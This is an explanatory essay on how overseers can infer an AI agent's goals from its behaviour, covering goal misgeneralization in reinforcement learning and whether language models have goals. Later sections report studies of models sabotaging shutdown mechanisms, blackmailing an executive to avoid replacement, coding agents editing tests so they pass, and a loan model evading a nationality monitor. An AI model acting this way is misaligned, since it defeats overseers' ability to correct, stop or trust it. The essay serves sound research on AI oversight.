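Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, so they must infer both the reward function and the *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward function into actions. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. For example, a coding agent that always passes its tests might be trying to pass them and doing it well, but it might equally be trying to fail them and always choosing the worst possible action for that goal.

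The second explanation sounds absurd, but we can't exclude it for being more complicated, because a program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only a few extra symbols to reverse both. Some even stranger explanations are among the simplest available. In one, the agent has no preferences and its planner produces this behaviour regardless. In another, the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does at each moment. More observation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

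If two explanations imply the same actions in every state, an overseer who only wants to predict the agent's next action can use either. The difference matters if someone wants to give the agent what it wants, or if its planner improves. A better planner would help the first coding agent pass more tests, but it would make the second start failing them. It is reasonable to assume that a trained agent has some competence, because training selected its behaviour for success. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this has to be an assumption, since behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

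### The same goal with different beliefs

Even an overseer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. The overseer may still be unable to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

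Two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects health fit everything the AI has seen. According to the first, B will make 80% of the new patients healthy and A only 20%. According to the second, A will make 80% healthy and B only 40%. The AI will choose B if it holds the first set of beliefs and A if it holds the second, although its goal and past behaviour are the same in both cases.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such beliefs can vary. In this example, the AI could believe that B's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. The range is wider if the AI may be pursuing a proxy for health. If the overseer knows only that the proxy counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy, the range is from 64 points lower to 82 points higher. With no known connection between the proxy and health, the overseer can't rule out any difference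 from −100 to +100 points.

Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range, sometimes enough to exclude an action. These are worst-case bounds that don't account for which beliefs are likely, and an overseer with other evidence about what the AI has learned could do better. But they show that an overseer may be right that the AI "wants patients to be healthy" and still be unable to predict its next prescription.

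### The coin, the corner, the gem and the keys

Agents could therefore learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this happening in deep reinforcement learning. They modified several simple video games so that two goals led to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour afterwards.

The best-known example is CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward, which is 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied widely, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end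 of the level.

The descriptions "it wants the coin" and "it moves right" would both have fitted what an overseer saw in the training levels. The second, more mechanical description better predicted what the agent did next.

In a second game, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Mice trained with larger regions did better, but the mice kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

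The third experiment tested whether the agent would follow colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n=102). This is misgeneralization if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines, but good generalization if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with both aims.

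In the last game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had the reverse. Half the keys in the test were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

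### Running past the wall

The CoinRun result rules out "it wants the coin" but leaves at least two other descriptions. The agent could have been moving right, or it could have been heading for the wall beside which the coin had always been. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable:

| Situation | If it wants the coin | If it wants to reach the wall | If it moves right | What it did |
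| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin at the wall, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| Wall it can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or returns to it | Runs on through the wall | Ran on every time (n=114) |

The agent also had a *value estimate*, which predicted how much reward would follow from each situation and helped to train its policy. The estimate was highest just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, even though the policy made the agent run past the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

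This makes it hard to say what "the agent" wanted. Someone who looked only at the value estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. To predict actions, we need to look at the policy, which "it moves right" describes best. Other descriptions remain possible, such as "it tries to reach the edge of the world", and telling them apart would take another test. But each well-chosen test removes some possibilities, as Amin and Singh's theory would lead us to expect.

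### Are simpler goals more likely?

One reply to the argument is that training favours some of the goals that earn the same reward over others, because networks learn some things more easily. An overseer who knew which things networks learn easily could then guess which goal an agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues themselves expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often. For example, an agent can move right without recognising a coin, and it picks up keys before it can open chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a more immediate interest in food and love.

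The reply is plausible, but simplicity can favour the wrong goal, and what is simple for a network may not be simple for the person watching it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the choice between the yellow gem and the red line in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original game shrank its images before the agent saw them, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent might therefore have chosen the gem because it was visible more often. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they repeated the same training 100 times with different random seeds, and most agents still strongly preferred the gem to the red line.

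When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. This seems to be because of how the game presents colour. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green image. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green image can't tell it from a green line. But a green line doesn't appear in the red image, so an agent that relies on that image goes to the gem.

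In another test with black backgrounds, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between those lines explained 56% of the variation in their preferences between the gem and the red line. Relying on one colour image therefore explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

A lower-level description, such as "it goes to whatever stands out in the green image", would have predicted behaviour in the new test better than "it prefers colour to shape", which was sensible but used human categories. The random seed also mattered. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A goal description that fits one agent may therefore fail for another trained the same way, so an overseer should repeat the tests after any retraining.

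### Predicting goals from training history

The newest results are more encouraging. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve learned to reach one object, and 96 learned to reach one and later learned to reach another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24. Most of the objects were new to the agent, and its training had never required it to choose between two.

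The agents could have behaved erratically. Instead, Brown and Young were able to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is higher by 1, the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. When the researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have.

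Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the gem. The two studies used different mazes, objects and networks, so "agents prefer colour" and "agents prefer shape" are both too broad. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent that had learned to seek diamonds and then red crosses still tended to value diamonds, even though they no longer gave it any reward. Two agents that are equally good at their latest task can therefore have different goals because of what they learned before.

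Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their method represents an agent as a handful of values, such as how strongly it prefers red or crosses, and simulates how each stage of training would change them. The method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. After fitting these 57 numbers to agents with one stage of training, the researchers could predict the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that used only the last stage did worse.

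This weakens the argument from training. An agent's success on the last task may not reveal its goal, but its whole training history, together with the goals of similar agents, narrows the possibilities. It is unclear how far this extends, because the researchers used one type of network in one type of maze and trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that different seeds would sometimes have produced different preferences.

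### More varied training

Another answer to the argument is to change the training so that the goals no longer coincide. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing so in only 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level. Their agent learned to collect the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where the coin had never appeared in training.

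A share of 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice in three kinds of maze and varied the share of mazes in which pursuing the proxy did not achieve the intended goal. With ordinary training, mice learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. A version of keys and chests also needed about 10%. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, 1% was enough.

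The researchers' alternative was to train for the worst case instead of the average. They define an agent's *regret* in a situation as the shortfall from the best possible result:

regret = best possible reward − reward the agent obtains

In the example with 100 mazes, the corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of at most 0.02, which is easy to overlook. An adversary trying to make the mouse's regret as large as possible would choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the regret is close to 1. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest against such an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the best on this measure is also within 0.02 of the best possible reward for any mix of the same mazes. The corner-seeker's regret against the adversary is far too large to meet that condition.

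Current methods only approximate this. One stores mazes in which the agent has had high regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced one also creates new mazes by making small changes to the stored ones. In the corner maze, both methods worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner. When the researchers also supplied the best possible reward for each maze, the advanced method worked in all three games, even when the goals called for different behaviour in only one maze in 100,000.

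Without that help, the adversary had to estimate the best possible reward from what the agent had achieved so far. In keys and chests, the estimates were so poor that the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. When the goals never required different behaviour in the original mazes, the method worked only if its changes could create mazes in which they did.

Minimax regret also requires a correct reward in the unusual situations, and developers can't always provide one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent that answers questions about the weather. Its developers grade the answers using measurements from a weather station. The agent's goal could be to report what it believes or to give answers the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' marks are always right in training, both goals lead to the same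 answers. But if the station's wind gauge later jams at zero and only the agent realises this, the first goal would lead it to report wind and the second to report none.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the first goal, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An adversary wouldn't help, because developers who don't know that the gauge has jammed will mark "no wind" as correct, and the agent that says so will appear to have no regret. Like the theorem about the corner-seeking mouse, this one shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining the agent's internal states.

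### Testing for an instrumental goal

An overseer may also want to know whether an agent pursues a goal only as a means to another goal. To test this, the overseer can create a situation in which the first goal no longer serves the second, and see whether the agent still pursues it. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests experiment works this way. If there are three chests and six keys, an agent that wants keys only to open chests has no reason to collect more than three. Their agent kept collecting keys, so its behaviour suggests that it did not want them only to open chests.

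Shah and colleagues describe a case where the answer depended on training. Their agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster but brought no reward in itself. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes and another in 100-step episodes, then tested both for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained in longer episodes collected almost only apples, while the other still picked up many shields. This is probably because the shorter episodes usually ended while monsters remained, so that agent had little experience of shields being useless. The researchers illustrate the behaviour with videos they selected by hand, but they also provide randomly selected ones.

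In another of their experiments, an agent had to visit several places in the right order, and learned to do so alongside an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its rewards, so it had the information it needed to discover the mistake.

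When an agent persists like this, there are at least three possible explanations. It may value the means for its own sake, it may have a habit no longer connected to any goal, or it may wrongly believe that the means is still useful. For example, the agent that collected too many shields might not have registered that the monsters were gone. The researchers could check whether its other behaviour changes when the monsters disappear, such as whether it stops running away.

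If an agent stops collecting shields, that doesn't prove much by itself either. The second agent may have collected shields for protection, or it may have followed the rule "pick up shields when there is a monster in view". The researchers could test this by adding a new danger that shields also stop but that doesn't look like a monster. If the agent wants protection, it should start collecting shields again once it has had a chance to learn what they do against the new danger.

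## What a language model's goal could be

The agents in these mazes and games had only a few possible goals, such as a coin, a wall or a yellow gem, and researchers could move each one to see which the agent followed. People disagree about what the possible goals of a language model are. It might aim to predict the next token, earn reward, help the user, finish the user's task or play a character, or it might have no stable goal at all. An overseer can compare these candidates by working out what behavior to expect under each one but not the others.

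### Predicting the next token

The claim that a language model "only predicts the next token" accurately describes the first stage of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give an example: after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training adjusts the network to make "way" more likely. The usual measure of error for one token is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

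If the model gives "way" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Training reduces the average loss over a very large amount of text.

Predicting the next token is a training objective. Calling it the model's behavioural goal is a further claim, and an odd one, because when a model writes an answer, there is no existing text to match and its own output becomes the next token. A model that wanted accurate predictions could write the same word over and over, or steer users towards predictable replies. Assistants don't normally do either, and this stage of training gave them no reason to, since the text was fixed and no prediction could change what came next. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare "reduce training loss" with the idea that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Spreading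 genes may explain how an animal came to be as it is, but we don't expect the animal to think about it.

The best case for keeping next-token prediction is that it describes what training designed the model to do, without claiming anything about what the model wants. A comment on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in favour of attributing beliefs and goals to language models, makes this argument. An image classifier is easier to understand as something training designed to sort images than as something that wants to sort them. Similarly, the description "it continues a text the way such texts usually continue" lets us predict a good deal about a model that has been through only the first stage of training. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, imagines a network trained to predict the next move in millions of chess games by players of all levels. It would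 play fairly well but sometimes make illegal moves. If one side had blundered several times, we should expect the network to continue that side's game badly, whereas a program that wanted to win would look for the best move.

Describing the model's goal as next-token prediction is much less useful for conversations. Frankish asked ChatGPT a series of questions about where the novelist Balzac was married. Anyone who assumed the model believed that the wedding was in Berdychiv could predict the gist of its answers, including which town it would tell a devoted reader to visit. To predict the same answers from the goal of next-token prediction, they would need to know which word sequences the model assigns high probability, which is most of what they were trying to find out.

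The word "only" is also misleading. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing some physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. They also describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In one test, the network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves, yet it played just as well when a game began with the fourth. The description "it makes legal moves" predicted this result, unlike "it repeats sequences it has seen".

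Later training weakens the case further, because it rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks instead of accurate predictions. The network still produces a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities are no longer estimates of how an existing text would continue. Saying "it predicts the next token" is then much like saying "it outputs characters" in the example of the shop's coding agent. The description fits whatever the agent does and doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next.

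### Earning reward

Reward is the training objective in the later stages, so the same caution applies. We would expect an agent that pursued reward itself to look for whatever determines its grade and to change its behaviour when the grading changes. Coding agents that rewrite tests seem to fit this description, but Smith and colleagues think learned reflexes probably explain the behaviour better than pursuit of reward does.

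Smith and colleagues discuss another team's model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. It wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The team had deliberately biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. This behaviour fits both "it hides nationality from the monitor to earn reward" and "it describes some nationalities more harshly". Smith and colleagues expect the second, lower-level description to be right because the training was so narrow, though they say it would take more investigation to tell.

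One test would be to tell the model that the monitor is off. If it was hiding nationality to earn reward, it could now state the applicant's nationality. If it had only a reflex, it should keep using the harsh wording.

### Helping the user or finishing the task

The most useful description of a coding agent in the middle of a long job is probably that it is trying to finish the user's task. Goldstein and Levinstein note that such agents divide an objective into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and revise plans that fail. An overseer who knows what the user requested can ignore most possible commands when predicting the agent's next one.

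Goldstein and Levinstein see it as a weakness that the goal comes from the user's prompt and not from the agent. This matters less for prediction, since we can often predict what employees will do from their instructions too. But the forecast may not hold once the prompt changes, and it is least informative when the request is incomplete, as when nobody has told the shop's agent what to do about a test that contradicts the written fee.

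Helping the user, pleasing the user and finishing the task can also conflict. Suppose the shop's owner wrongly believes that the fee is 7 and asks the agent to confirm it. An agent that aims to please will agree, while one that aims to help will correct the owner. "Finishing whatever task it gets" is also too broad a description of the goal of at least some models. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models found that Claude consistently avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm (quoted in Daily Nous, 2025).

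### Playing a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) attribute goals to the characters a model plays, not to the model. They distinguish these characters from the *simulator*, which consists of the network, the procedure for choosing tokens, and the user interface. A character can appear to have goals if the role-play is convincing. In their view, the simulator has no goals, and it doesn't play characters to serve some hidden purpose.

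On this view, a model prompted to play a ruthless trader should behave like one, while someone who thinks the model itself wants to help would expect some helpfulness to persist. Role-play can still do harm, as when a coding agent deletes a real database in character. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once a character can send emails, the difference between pretending to act for itself and really doing so starts to look unimportant.

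In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a more recent explanation of which character will appear. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users interact with something like a character in a story the model is writing. *LLMs roleplay characters* traces the idea to earlier online essays, including *Simulators* by Janus and *the void* by nostalgebraist. Developers also shape the character deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes training that aims to build traits, values and manner into a model's weights, so that the same persona underlies every conversation.

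If Marks and colleagues are right, an overseer can predict an assistant partly by asking what sort of person would act as it does. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, reports that Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Claude couldn't keep that promise, so a goal of being helpful doesn't explain it, but a character based on people might well make one like it. This view also fits "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Someone who does one bad thing is more likely to do others, so training that selects a character should have wide effects. The spread would be surprising if training only strengthened separate habits.

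But knowing a character's goals may not help much to predict what it does. *ANIMASK* (2026) gave six models from different providers characters with personalities, relationships and conflicting goals, let them interact over long stretches of 40 stories, and compared the results with the original continuations. The models' versions converged, and most often the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible and waited. How well a model answered interview questions in character didn't predict how much the persona affected its choices.

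An overseer who knew only the characters' goals would therefore have expected far more to happen. Supporters of the persona view could reply that a cautious Assistant was playing all the other characters. That is possible, but the overseer would then need to know about the Assistant's caution as well as the goals in the prompt.

### Is there anything it wants?

*Interpretationists* such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this to the view that language models, like libraries and photocopiers, only pass on what people have written. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because a person wrote the original. But language models also make up names for new things, and these names can't get their reference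 from a human original. If the model intended to name something, that would explain how the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald stress that intentions in this sense require neither consciousness nor intelligence.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which they consider potentially the most serious objection to attributing beliefs and desires to it. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. On that view, an agent's apparent goals could be a loose mix of tendencies from different stages of training and different instructions.

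Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess on Tuesday has the goal of winning and no goal concerning the poetry it wrote on Monday. The goal description then works within a single session, but an overseer who wants to predict Wednesday's behaviour has to learn how prompts produce goals. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This reply is informative only if some behaviour would count against it. If agreeing with users and correcting them both count as pleasing them, the description doesn't help predict which the model will do.

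Frankish adopts Dennett's intentional stance, on which we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish argues that informing or advising people would not meet any need of a language model, and concludes that language models have very many beliefs but only one goal, which is to play the "chat game". A player of this game gives replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation. Users can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

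Attributing only the desire to play the chat game works well for a chatbot that only replies. Frankish attributes more desires to people because what they say is connected to much of what they do. Language agents now have some of these connections too. If a coding agent reruns the tests after an edit and keeps working until they pass, "it wants the tests to pass" predicts actions that "it wants to play the chat game" does not. By Frankish's standard, that may be enough to justify attributing another desire to the agent.

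Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, an overseer could use a behavioural goal to predict which file an agent will edit, because the prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent's words mean anything.

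### Two unknowns instead of one

Smith and colleagues explain why goals are harder to infer for language models than for animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so knowing two often lets us work out the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. A hungry dog that ignores a bowl of food, for example, probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and have only the action as evidence.

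The shop's coding agent shows the problem. It has changed the expected fee in the test from 5 to 7, and the overseer doesn't know what it believed the fee to be:

| | It believes the fee is 5 | It believes the fee is 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants the tests to pass | Edits the test, if that is easiest | Edits the test |
| It wants to fix the bug | Corrects the shop's code | Edits the test |

Three of the four combinations lead to the same edit. If the overseer knew that the agent believed the fee was 5, the edit would be good evidence that it wanted the tests to pass.

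The obvious solution, stating the fee in the prompt, can leave the agent's goal unclear. According to Smith and colleagues, a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's do, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If the prompt says that the fee is 5 and the manager hates failing tests, the agent might edit the test because it wants a pass, or because it is playing an employee who would edit it.

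It is also hard to separate a language model's statements from its actions. We can catch a person in a lie when their actions contradict their words, but a chatbot's only actions are its words. If it contradicts itself, it isn't clear which statement reflects its beliefs. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may be easier to study because they do more than produce statements. If the shop's agent reports that it corrected the code when it changed only the test, the overseer can compare the report with the edit. Even then, the mismatch could come from a plan to mislead or from a habit of writing positive summaries.

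### Do a model's preferences motivate it?

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. When researchers offer a model many choices between pairs of outcomes, its answers usually fit a consistent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such rankings also affect how well a model performs.

Researchers gave seven models choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving different animals, and adopting various policies. They used some of the choices to calculate a score for each outcome. The further one outcome's score is above another's, the more likely the model is to choose it. These scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of the remaining choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the work, reports some disturbing preferences, with models valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa much more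 than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

The researchers then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, all as entries in a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. In each pair of entries, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing about the outcomes. Further comparisons tested whether anything else in the prompt affected quality. Without ties, the results were:

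| Entry compared | Compared with | How often judges preferred the first (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning brings an outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best | No such request | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Winning brings a harmful outcome | No outcome stated | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

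Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing, although the models could clearly write better when urged to. Larger gaps in preference didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference on the essays, the only task on which the researchers tried it.

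The models worked harder when asked, as we would expect if they follow instructions, and wrote better as a "world-class" essayist, as the role-play view predicts. If they pursued the outcomes they rank highly, they should also have written better essays for those outcomes, but they didn't. Their choices were consistent, though, which is evidence against the idea that nothing about these models is stable.

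The experiment's confidence interval allows for a small effect, and Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most capable models. They also didn't run the experiment on people, so we don't know how much better people would write to save pandas they will never see. One reader suggested that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Zhou and Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes had an effect in the same prompts, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

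Harmful outcomes made entries worse, but the reason is unclear. The models may have been trying to lose so that nobody would fund a bioweapon, or the mention of a bioweapon may have triggered something like a partial refusal. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the setup so that losing causes the harm. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while one that is only reacting to the topic should still write worse.

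*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models tend to choose the tasks they say motivate them more, and that reported motivation correlates strongly with effort and performance. In reply, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that when a model says it likes a task, it may only be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An overseer who learns that a model ranks one group of people above another should therefore watch its recommendations more closely than its effort.

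## When goal descriptions mislead overseers

An overseer who chooses the wrong description of an agent will probably prepare for the wrong problem. A description can make the agent's goal sound more dangerous than the evidence supports, or better. It can also treat each action so separately that people miss what the actions have in common. People have made all three mistakes with language agents. In several cases, researchers then changed the agent's situation and learned which description better predicted its behaviour.

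### Did the models want to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes sabotaged the mechanism.

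The agent's sabotage of its shutdown could be described as "it wants to survive" or as "it wants to finish the maths". Under the second description, staying switched on is only an instrumental goal. Both descriptions predicted sabotage as long as the shutdown came before the end of the maths.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, separated the two with a similar experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep calling a command to get its next problem, and then submit all its answers at the end. After the third call, it learned that the next one would shut the machine down. To comply, it had to make that call immediately. The team counted anything else as non-compliance, including fairly harmless actions such as saving its answers or reading the shutdown script. They then varied the instructions and the timing, with 1,000 episodes for each version:

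| Situation | If it wants to survive | If it wants to do what the user asked | How often it complied at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instructions about shutdown | Avoids shutdown | Tries to finish or save the maths | 7% |
| Told beforehand that it must allow shutdown | Avoids shutdown | Unclear, because two instructions conflict | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | Avoids shutdown | Complies | 100% |
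| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | Avoids shutdown even more | Complies | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | Avoids shutdown | Complies | 100% |

The last row is the most informative because the team restored the original instructions there and removed only the conflict with the maths, a change that shouldn't matter to a model that wants to survive. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes of each version. The team concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority.

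As the team acknowledged, these results don't exclude a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate under these instructions is probably below 0.3%, but it could be very different under another prompt.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not end it. Its strongest version said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own experiment, they also worked less well than the team's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions. Neither description explains this, because a model that wanted to survive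 shouldn't care where the instruction was, and one that was sorting out priorities should, if anything, have given the system prompt more weight.

A Palisade researcher later said that both sides agreed the main cause was something like a drive to complete tasks, not a general motive to survive. The title of the 2026 paper now mentions incomplete tasks. The two sides still disagreed about how much this matters. Critics of the reanalysis argued that a model that prevents its shutdown to finish a task is reasoning in just the way safety researchers have long worried about, because staying on helps with almost any task. An instruction about shutdown also doesn't cover other behavior, so the same model might do something else that nobody had thought to forbid.

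The reply was that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, the prompt can also limit how it pursues that goal. A goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next would be harder to control. An overseer who accepts the task description should test agents with shutdowns that interrupt unfinished work, since a test in which the agent has nothing left to do would miss the problem.

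### What did the model think the test was?

A third description is that the model thought getting around the shutdown was the puzzle. One critic of the reanalysis compared the experiment to a maths quiz where you've been told to hand over your pen if asked, and said hiding the pen would be strange. A member of the DeepMind team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because if a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, most players will assume the announcement is part of the game.

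Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In 33% of the episodes in which Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed to comply less often when told to do so, but 89% of those failures included such speculation. Gemini itself classified the episodes, and people checked a sample.

An agent that guesses wrongly what a test is for can get a considerably different result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose raised its success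 rate substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if not.

A model that fails such a test may therefore have guessed wrong about what the testers want, which is less sinister than wanting to escape control. The mistake is still dangerous, because an agent that takes a real shutdown for a puzzle will interfere with it.

The evidence against a survival motive also comes mostly from this one kind of experiment. In another set of 2025 experiments, Anthropic gave models a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their goals, which an unfinished task can't explain. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement really had the same goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

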